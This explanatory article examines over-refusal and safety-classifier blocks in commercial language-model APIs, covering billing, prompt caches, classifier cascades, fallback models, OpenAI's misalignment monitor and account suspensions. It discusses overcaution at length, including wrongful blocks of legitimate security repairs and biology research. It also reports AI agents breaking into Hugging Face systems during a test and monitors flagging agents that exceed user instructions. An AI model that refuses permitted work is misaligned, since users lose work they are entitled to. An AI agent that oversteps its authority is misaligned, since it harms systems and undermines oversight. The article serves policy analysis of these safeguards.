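# Over-refusal and safety-check interruptions in commercial language-model APIs, and who pays for them

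## What a customer buys and what counts as a wrongful block

Companies that develop large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access in two main ways. People can use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude, often for a monthly fee. Businesses and programmers can connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each use, so a hospital's records tool and a program that writes code may run on the same model.

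The providers run automated safety checks on this traffic, chiefly to keep the models from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The checks also stop some legitimate work. The customer may then have paid for half an answer, or a long automated task may end partway through. Providers widened some of these checks during 2026 as their models grew more capable. People disagree about who should bear the losses when legitimate work is blocked.

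### Tokens, caches and agents

Customers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of one. They pay for the input tokens they send and the output tokens the model generates. Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains. In December 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to the company's *Prompt caching* page.

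Customers can wait for the whole answer or stream it, receiving the text piece by piece as the model generates it. With streaming, a block can arrive before the model has returned any text (a pre-output block) or after the customer has received part of the answer (a mid-stream block).

Models keep no memory between requests. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", so software that continues a conversation has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI will store the history if a customer prefers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input every time. The repetition costs little in a short chat but makes up nearly all the traffic when an agent is working.

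An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent might search a code base, edit a file, run the tests and read the results before its next edit. Each step is a new request and adds material that later requests must include. A session is a series of linked requests with one growing history. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one software operation, recorded about 480,000 input tokens per request when its developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

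The prompt cache makes this affordable. The provider stores its processing of text that the model has recently read, and a later request that begins with the same text can reuse the stored work. On Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs 20 cents per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of fresh input. Writing to it costs $10 per million, somewhat more than fresh input. In the enterprise case study, 99.3% of the input came from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found much the same pattern in other recorded sessions, where the models reread about 260 cached tokens for every token they generated.

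Suppose a session has 100,000 tokens of history, and the next step adds 2,000 tokens of test results and produces 500 tokens of output. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading the history from the cache, writing the new results to it, and generating the output cost 2 cents each. If the cache is gone, the provider must process all 102,000 input tokens and store them again, and the same step costs $1.04.

A cache is easy to lose. The stored text must match the new request exactly from the beginning, so changing an early passage means paying again for everything after it, as *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out. An entry expires after five minutes without use, or after an hour if the customer paid more to write it. Each model also has its own cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code users warns that switching models mid-session means rereading the entire history without the cache,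 even when a safety check causes the switch.

One stop can cost a customer much more than the request it interrupted. The customer may cut the passage that triggered it, leave the session idle until a person can look at it, or move the work to another model, and any of these can mean paying to process the session's history again. Anthropic refunds the cost of reprocessing after some switches between models.

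### Four events that customers call a refusal

A customer who complains of "being refused" may mean any of four events, which differ in what the customer receives and what can be done next.

In a model refusal, the model itself writes that it will not help. Providers train models to do this. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusal arrives as standard text, so it looks like any other answer to the customer's software. A person or another model has to read the reply to learn that the request failed.

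A classifier block comes from the safety classifier, a separate automated system that scores requests and outputs for risk and can stop them regardless of what the model would have written. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer then receives a response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually the name of a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". The response contains no text if the block came before output. If it came mid-stream, Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial output. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and the answer never starts if the request fails them. For some customers, OpenAI returns an error on the single request, sometimes mid-stream. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check does not by itself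 mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

Sometimes the session continues after a block, but the answer comes from a model other than the one the customer chose. Anthropic calls this a fallback. After a classifier blocks a request, the provider reruns it on a different and usually less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers must set it up themselves. OpenAI did something similar early in 2026 with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page from that time describes routing traffic that looked risky from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, and says the system might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security.

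The last event is a suspension, which affects more than a single request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The suspension may apply only to the user concerned if the business labels each of its users with an identifier, but otherwise it may apply to the whole organisation.

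The argument over cost is mainly about classifier blocks and the switches that follow them. In both, an automated system intervenes in a request that the model might have answered, and the provider sets the rule for what the customer pays. Model refusals also matter because much of the academic research measures them, and suspensions matter because repeated blocks can lead to one.

### When a block is wrong

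In November 2026 a product engineer in Estonia asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project. The agent found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and the engineer told it to go ahead, but a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer, who blogs as techtipsy, then used GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, to demonstrate the flaw, help repair it and check the repair. This account comes from techtipsy's angry post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), which does not reproduce the blocked request, so outsiders cannot judge exactly what triggered the classifier. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that benign security work can trigger its "cyber" category.

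Over-refusal means declining a request that the provider's own policy, or a reasonable reading of it, would allow. A false positive, in the strict sense, is a block of content that the classifier was not meant to catch. If the engineer's account is accurate, the blocked repair appears to be both, because owners are allowed to repair their own software and a classifier aimed at attackers is not meant to block such repairs.

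Other cases are harder to label, and researchers disagree on how to define over-refusal. The usual definition covers refusals of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, so whether a refusal is wrong depends on whether the request is safe. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) takes this definition from XSTest, a 2024 collection of 250 handwritten safe prompts, and builds on OR-Bench, a later set of 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are benign.

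*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead judges a refusal by the task requested. Refusing to translate a hateful passage counts as over-refusal because translation is a benign task, even when the passage is not. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that the usual definition leaves out a class of mistakes. One of its examples is a tenant who wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. The request involves breaking a rule, so it is not "safe" in XSTest's sense, but the rule may not deserve to be enforced. A benchmark of safe prompts would not record this refusal as an error.

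For paying customers, the more important ambiguity is in how providers use "false positive". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope" content, but later applies the term to requests inside the safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) also uses the term loosely. It explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were likely benign, and calls the results false positives. These blocks are not false positives in the strict sense, because the classifiers did what Anthropic built them to do.

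Neither sense covers a drug researcher. In its August post, Anthropic describes how scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similar work today would involve questions about toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic classes as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve a treatment or a weapon. Fable 5's biology classifier blocks such requests by design. Anthropic wrote that the model was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that it intended to fix this by giving vetted researchers access.

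The provider therefore does not count it as an error when a researcher's request fails in this way, because the classifier detected what it was designed to detect. The researcher has still lost legitimate work or had to accept a weaker model's answer. Whether this is over-refusal depends on which policy it is judged against. Anthropic plainly does not object to developing medicines, but its rule for this model excludes most of the questions involved in developing them.

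A provider can therefore truthfully report a low rate of false positives in biology while blocking much of what professional biologists ask. The choice of definition also has financial consequences, because Anthropic now charges for some pre-output blocks on the grounds that false positives in those categories are few.

Anthropic's June post gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that its classifiers should block, even though the purpose may be defensive. By that rule, it was reasonable to block the engineer's opening request, to look for weak points. There was much less reason to block the one-line repair that followed, though both were part of the same afternoon's work on the engineer's own product.

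### Who can bear the cost

A block, or the lack of one, can harm four parties. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the character it intends for its models, distinguishes the company itself, the operators who build on its API, and those operators' users. It adds third parties, who give the model no instructions but whose interests also deserve weight.

The provider loses money when it processes a request without charging for it, and when a frustrated customer takes the work elsewhere, as the Estonian engineer did. The API customer, which Anthropic calls an "operator", may pay for tokens that produced nothing useful and for staff time spent restarting a session. The operator's end users go without an answer, and often can't tell that a company they have never dealt with blocked it. An operator can also lose its access because of one end user's suspicious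 requests.

Third parties are those the checks exist to protect, such as a hospital that an attacker might shut down or anyone a pathogen could infect. They are harmed when dangerous requests get through. A mistaken block can also harm them, if it leaves a flaw in software they rely on unrepaired or delays a treatment. Askell and Carlsmith accept that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and usually has a downside, even when that downside is worth accepting.

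A provider might be right to block a class of mostly innocent requests, and its customers might still have a fair claim not to be billed for the blocks, or to be compensated for lost work. But charging for blocks might discourage people from probing the safeguards for weaknesses. When a safety check stops legitimate work, who should bear the loss, and how much should that depend on whether the block was a mistake or a deliberate precaution?

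## How a safety check stops a request or a whole session

A request to a guarded model passes through several automated checks. Depending on where a check stops the request, the customer receives nothing, part of an answer, or an answer from another model. Whether the session can continue depends mostly on what stays in its history.

### The route of one request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's design for such checks, which places one classifier before the model and another after it. The input classifier scores the customer's text. If the score is above a set threshold, the customer gets a pre-output block. Otherwise the model starts to generate its answer, and at every token the output classifier produces a new score, which estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer would be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the system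 stops the stream.

The classifier can block an answer partway through because the system streams text to the user as the model generates it. Anthropic could hold back every answer until the classifier had scored all of it, but chat and coding tools would then feel slow, and the researchers treated streaming as a requirement. The system cannot reverse a block, even if the rest of the answer would have shown the text to be harmless.

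The classifiers are themselves language models. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They then used a model to generate examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

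An early prototype of Anthropic's safety classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site, because researchers had tuned it to resist attack above all else. They then lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the same method also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The range of subjects a provider guards therefore has a considerable effect on how often it interrupts customers.

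A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. Testers had found ways around a system that scored questions and answers separately, so the new "exchange classifier" scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It is harder to defeat but takes about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

To reduce the computation required, the researchers arranged the checks in a cascade. A lightweight detector screens all the traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the detector flags. The detector can be highly sensitive because a flag only triggers the second check and doesn't block anything by itself. In the final version, the detector is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model already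 computes these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. A single flag blocks everything after it, so the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens to make one odd word less likely to end an answer.

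They tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 in a "shadow" deployment, which scores requests without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, so more than 99% of the requests the probe flagged would have gone through. The computing overhead was about a fortieth of the single exchange classifier's. If the older pair cost roughly what Sharma and colleagues had measured, the new checks add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so the expense of checking is a weak argument for charging customers when a check goes wrong.

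The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also noted that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and Anthropic's checks on its Fable models cover more subjects. So a biologist or security engineer using Fable should expect to be blocked far more often than once in 2,000 requests.

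OpenAI uses similar parts in a different order. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which also work on the model's activations, to its two larger GPT-5.6 models. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the stream resumes, so some customers will see an answer stall and then continue. OpenAI uses this for its higher-risk cases and trains the classifiers separately for each model.

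All conversations also go through a two-tier scan. A fast classifier detects only whether the subject is biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a language model trained as a "safety reasoner" identifies which kind of threat the response might serve and blocks high-risk responses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this cascade design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to layers that needed more.

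Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the customer as well as the request itself. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with a second, stricter refusal boundary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies this boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and the boundary rules out most of the dual-use security work the model would otherwise do.

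### What the customer's software receives

Web services answer every request with a numeric code, and 200 means success. Anthropic's API returns 200 even when it blocks a request. In a blocked response, the `stop_reason` field contains "refusal" instead of the "end_turn" used for a finished answer. In a batch, a large job that a customer submits for later processing, the API marks a blocked item "succeeded". Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will miss refusals, and advises them to count refusals separately.

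The response usually names one of five categories:

| Category | Why the classifier blocked the request |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | It could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploits |
| `bio` | It could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods |
| `frontier_llm` | It could help develop competing AI models |
| `reasoning_extraction` | It asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer |
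| `general_harms` | It falls under another part of the usage policy |

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists the only three categories that existed when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026: `cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`.

Not all of these categories exist to protect the public. Anthropic bases the `frontier_llm` category on its commercial terms, which restrict the use of its models to build rivals. The category is aimed at a narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure to train a model across many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic elsewhere calls the reasoning check a "distillation" classifier; distillation means training one model on another's output. Both categories appear to protect Anthropic's own business at least as much as anyone else's safety, which makes it harder to argue that customers should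 pay for the mistakes for the public good.

The reasoning category can also block requests from ordinary software. Many developers ask a model to fill in a field called "reasoning" before it answers, or to keep a running log of its thoughts. Anthropic lists both among the common causes of this block. The wording may be in a tool description that the developer wrote months ago and the end user has never seen. Anthropic suggests changing the prompt to ask for a short explanation, or using the API's setting for summarised reasoning.

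OpenAI reports a cybersecurity stop with the error code `cyber_policy`. If an organisation has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep its traffic, OpenAI checks individual requests and may return the error for just one, possibly in the middle of a streamed answer. For everyone else, the code means a suspension. OpenAI can also suspend organisations with zero retention, so for them the code alone does not show whether they have lost one answer or the use of the model.

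An error is hard to overlook, but an agent that receives an empty "success" response from Anthropic may treat the task as finished unless its developer has written code to check for the refusal.

### Why one block can end a session

Suppose a company leaves a coding agent running overnight to update its online shop's software. At the fortieth step, the agent opens a file of notes on an old break-in, which contains a sample of the attacker's code. The notes are now part of the session's history, so the next request to the model includes them. This triggers the cyber classifier, and the agent gets back an empty response.

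A safety check can stop a request because of text the user didn't type. Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, connected services, web search results and files. A person chatting with a model usually has some idea which of their sentences might have triggered the check, but if the text was in a file an agent read, the agent's owner may not know that the file exists.

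Software often retries a failed request. Here the retry carries the same history, including the attacker's code, and Bricken and colleagues warn that it will trigger the block again. Telling the agent to leave the notes alone and do something else may not help either, because that instruction would come at the end of the same history. Anthropic also counts blocked requests towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much the customer can send in a given time, so retries use up that limit.

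A mid-stream block can also cut off a tool call, which is a short structured instruction an agent generates to run a program on given data. The fragment is not valid JSON, the format that tool calls use, so the software cannot run it. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to leave such fragments out of the next request, together with any reasoning the model produced just before the stop. Changes from earlier steps remain in place, so if the agent had altered the shop's database and was about to alter the program that reads it, the two will no longer match.

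A person at the keyboard could resolve this in a few minutes, but the overnight agent runs unattended, so the session stops at step forty unless the developer planned for a refusal.

### Ways to continue

When a safety check stops a request, Anthropic suggests that users of its apps edit their previous message and try again, which often helps if the message contained something the task did not need. OpenAI recommends a narrower request with only the necessary context, but cautions that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

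Removing the passage that triggered the check is harder for an agent. Anthropic's response gives a category but doesn't identify the passage, so someone has to search a history that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The agent may also need the passage, for example if it describes a flaw the agent is supposed to repair. Editing an early passage also invalidates the prompt cache.

The usual alternative is to fall back to another model. Anthropic sends blocked biology and model-development requests from Fable to Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Requests in the reasoning category have no fallback. If a user of Anthropic's apps has turned automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or picks another model. According to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI added an option in July 2026 for ChatGPT and Codex users to retry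 a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Anthropic's API customers can set up the switch to another model in two places. For server-side fallback, which is still in beta, the customer adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request. If a classifier blocks the request, Anthropic reruns the request on the model it recommends for that category, or on up to three models the customer has listed, and returns a single response naming the model that answered. If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already delivered, but if the answer isn't streamed, it starts from the beginning.

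The fallback setting works on Anthropic's own API and on one of the two ways of using Claude through Google Cloud, but not for batches or for Haiku 5.5. Even where it works, the second model may also block the request, because it has its own classifiers. If the second model is overloaded, or the customer has reached its rate limit for that model, the original refusal stands. A company that depends on fallback therefore has to keep spare capacity on a model it may rarely use.

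In client-side fallback, the customer's software detects the refusal and sends the request to another model. Anthropic supplies code for this that works on every platform, including those without the server-side setting. Customers can also write their own code, but then they must themselves claim Anthropic's credit for reprocessing the history.

In both arrangements, the API drops the Fable model's stored reasoning when the new model takes over, because Opus models cannot read it. The history still shows which files the agent opened and what it changed, but it doesn't show why the agent rejected an approach unless the agent gave a reason at the time.

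After a server-side fallback, Anthropic stores a fingerprint of the conversation's opening text together with the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, later requests that continue the conversation and include the `fallbacks` setting go straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it saves the customer the cost and delay of retrying the first model, which would very probably fail.

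However, one flagged file can put the rest of the session on the weaker model. If the shop's agent finishes with the break-in notes at step forty-one and spends the next two hundred steps on page layouts, Opus will do the layouts for as long as the record lasts. Those later responses do not carry the marker that announces a switch, because no model declined anything on those turns, so the customer has to check the usage record to see which model did the work. Anthropic also does not promise that the routing will hold. If a person returns to the session after a long break, the API may try Fable again with the notes still in the history, and the classifier may block it again.

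In larger jobs, a main agent often starts subagents and gives each a part of the work, such as searching the code or writing tests. Each subagent has its own history and makes its own requests. Bricken and colleagues point out that only the agent that receives the refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others stay on Fable. This limits the damage and may even be a reason to divide up work, because a file that triggers a refusal then affects one subagent's history and not the main agent's.

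Anthropic has no switch that turns on fallback for a whole account or session, so every request has to include the setting. Developers may add it to the main agent but forget the subagents or the separate code behind a "retry" button. Anthropic observes that a handler which resends requests without the setting omits fallback from the requests most likely to need it. If a safety check stops a subagent's request that lacks fallback, the subagent returns nothing, and the main agent may continue as though the search had found no results.

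Anthropic's customers can often avoid losing a session by using these tools, but only if they know about them beforehand. A developer who has never seen a refusal in testing has little reason to look for them.

### When the agent's behaviour triggers the stop

All the checks described so far look for dangerous content, but in September 2026 OpenAI began stopping conversations when an agent appears to be doing something its user did not ask for.

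OpenAI set up monitoring around its own research after agents running its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the monitoring. Activation classifiers run at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destruction. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing that it monitors, close to the figure for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers and far above that for their 2026 successors.

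OpenAI extended a similar system to its customers when it released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the system covers all tool use by the model outside the company, at "significant compute cost". The system looks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions before doing something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting files.

The coverage in the API depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sets out three cases:

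| How the customer sends requests | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with stored reasoning, a connection that stays open (WebSockets) or OpenAI's method for condensing a long history | Send alerts and stop the conversation |
| Responses API without any of these | Send alerts only |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, as this system does not cover it |

To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise that a series of requests belongs together, which the three features in the top row make possible. Developers also adopt these features for long agent sessions, so the sessions with the most work to lose are the most likely to be ones the monitor can stop.

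The monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for it. The agent may have finished an action by the time the monitor raises a concern about it, and OpenAI states that a stop does not undo anything. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the monitor may prevent a second deletion, but it does not restore the folder. Customers can receive an alert with a field recording whether OpenAI registered a block, but a value of "true" does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

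A stopped request returns code 403 ("forbidden") with the label `misalignment_policy_violation`. If the answer was already streaming, the error can arrive partway through. OpenAI tells developers to stop the agent, not retry automatically, keep their records, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The API has no general way to resume the conversation, though the customer can presumably start a new one from its own records, without the model's stored reasoning.

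People using OpenAI's own products are better off. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users of ChatGPT and Codex can often read the monitor's findings and let the agent continue if they are satisfied. In some cases, such as on mobile or under zero data retention, the chat instead ends without a detailed explanation.

OpenAI treats a flag as inconclusive. It may mean that the agent went wrong or that legitimate work looked like an agent going wrong. Before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's checks would sometimes interrupt long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

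When serious misbehaviour is rare, even a very accurate monitor will produce many false alarms. OpenAI simulated the behaviour of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, on 50,319 internal coding tasks. Its Astra system card reports 42 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, or about one for every 1,200 tasks. A monitor that caught all 42 but wrongly stopped one in a thousand of the remaining tasks would stop about 50 agents that had done nothing seriously wrong, more than it stopped correctly. Real customers' agents may behave worse than OpenAI's, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI describes its thresholds as "conservative", which suggests that it accepts some needless stops to miss fewer real cases.

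The case for making customers bear these losses is also different. A biology classifier protects other people from the customer, or from someone posing as a customer, whereas the misalignment monitor mostly protects the customer's own files and data from an agent the customer is running. Many businesses would gladly accept an occasional lost session in return for that protection. But they might reasonably object that the monitor guards against a fault in OpenAI's model, and that the API gives them no way to overrule a mistaken stop, though Codex users often can.

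### Limits on a whole organisation

Repeated flags can end a customer's access to a model, as well as a single session. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it began sorting requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

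In cybersecurity cases, the suspension is temporary. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period, after which access returns, and customers who think OpenAI made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner. For a company whose product runs on the model, losing access for a week could do more harm than many individual blocked requests.

The risk is greatest for businesses with many end users. A tutoring service might have 50,000 students, one of whom keeps asking about nerve agents, but to OpenAI all the requests come from the same customer. The `safety_identifier`, a stable code that the business attaches to each end user's requests, is meant to let OpenAI act against one user alone. OpenAI advises scrambling names or email addresses so that the code reveals no personal information. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says that it suspends a single user only after human review and warnings.

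OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it. Developers have to add it separately in each of OpenAI's interfaces. It works only if the business can keep a blocked user from opening a new account. If the violations continue under new identifiers, the whole organisation may still lose access.

An organisation suspended over cybersecurity regains access after a week or on appeal, but an individual user can be blocked with neither option. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, currently in biology and chemistry, it blocks the user's identifier completely, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". This leaves a student who is wrongly flagged over a chemistry question with no such way to regain access.

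OpenAI may also respond more mildly by adding monitoring to an account, tightening the blocking, or prompting the user to apply for verified access. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same work can serve attack and defence, and that it will catch some valuable defensive work. Without identifiers, this enforcement also affects end users who sent nothing suspicious but use the same product as someone who did.

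## The case for blocking widely at first

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that they launched their strongest models of 2026 with checks that would stop a lot of harmless work. They argue that this was necessary to launch when they did. A model that can help a vaccine researcher can also help someone build a weapon, and no classifier yet distinguishes the two uses reliably. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Claude Fable 5 by "weeks or months". It blocked nearly all of biology in the meantime so that people in other fields could start using the model.

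On this argument, even biologists lose very little. If Anthropic had held Fable back, they would have kept using an Opus model, and an Opus model also answered them when Fable's classifier blocked their questions. Lawyers and game developers got a better model. Compared with a delay, a wide block seems to help some customers and harm none.

That is nearly right, but it leaves out the time lost to the interruption. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes preparing detailed instructions for rewriting a genomics program in another programming language. Fable immediately rejected them and offered Opus 4.8 instead, which Patro could have used from the start. An agent blocked halfway through a long session could lose more work.

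### How dangerous the models are

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair defines two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential, and Anthropic treats this model as having done so, like many earlier ones. A model reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that this model does not, but that the judgment was much less clear than for its predecessors.

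The strongest evidence for the second level came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If the model can make up for missing expertise here, it might do so for an attacker too. But six teams is a small sample, and all of them had the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

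Anthropic also asked five teams to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high benefit at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model. The case for wide blocking in biology therefore rests on a small chance of enormous harm rather than on a demonstration that the model can produce a weapon.

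The evidence on hacking is more direct, because testers can safely try an attack on software. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, the model found two more that nobody had reported and used them in a working attack. In another test, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached.

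### Where to draw the line

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also expects capable attackers to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes.

If the provider lowers the score at which its classifier blocks a request, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Raising that threshold has the opposite effect. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

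Suppose that a fraction *p* of the requests with a certain score are harmful. Answering a harmful request does an average harm of *H*, and blocking a legitimate one causes an average loss of *B*. Blocking all the requests with that score is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a mistaken block costs $10 and answering a harmful request does $10 million of harm on average, the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Among requests right at that threshold, it would block about a million legitimate ones for each harmful one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the basic argument for a safety margin, which is that a provider can have good reason to block requests it knows are almost certainly innocent.

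*H* and *B* are easy to get wrong. *H* should include only the harm that Fable's answer adds to what an attacker could do with an Opus model or a search engine. *B* is small if the customer promptly gets a good answer from the fallback model, and much larger if an overnight session stops.

The formula leaves out another purpose of the margin, which is to guard against attackers who reword a request until it gets past the classifier. If the threshold sits right at the edge of the dangerous material, slightly disguising a dangerous request is enough to get it through. Anthropic argues that with a wide margin, most attackers who use such tricks only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. A classifier that judged ordinary requests perfectly might therefore still need a margin against people trying to fool it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made its cybersecurity margin much larger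 than in any earlier launch.

With a large enough *H*, this argument would justify blocking every request, or never releasing the model, since some attacks will get past any classifier. Anthropic released Fable, so it must have accepted some risk in return for the benefits. The argument supports having a margin, but it can't show how wide the margin should be without estimates of *H* and *B*. Anthropic explained its choice with diagrams of the margin rather than such estimates.

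### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. It acknowledged in its system card that it had put classifier coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Almost every biology question went to Opus 4.8 instead.

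The testing company Vals AI scored Fable twice, first counting the answers that Opus gave as a fallback and then counting every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the stricter method lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. As the providers' argument would predict, refusals badly affected a few kinds of work and hardly affected most others.

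The two models were available for three days after launch. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do everything Fable had done through the bypass.

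The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had developed closely with officials. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so blocking in cybersecurity widened at first and narrowed only later.

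That change is hard to justify by the danger of the reported bypass alone. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already do the same work, so an attacker would have lost little unless Opus's own safeguards intervened. The stronger justification may be that the change helped bring Fable back. Every customer had lost the model for 19 days over something Anthropic considered routine defensive work, and many would presumably accept some extra interruptions to avoid another suspension. But customers would then be putting up with blocks because of how a government might react to a bypass, even a harmless one, rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

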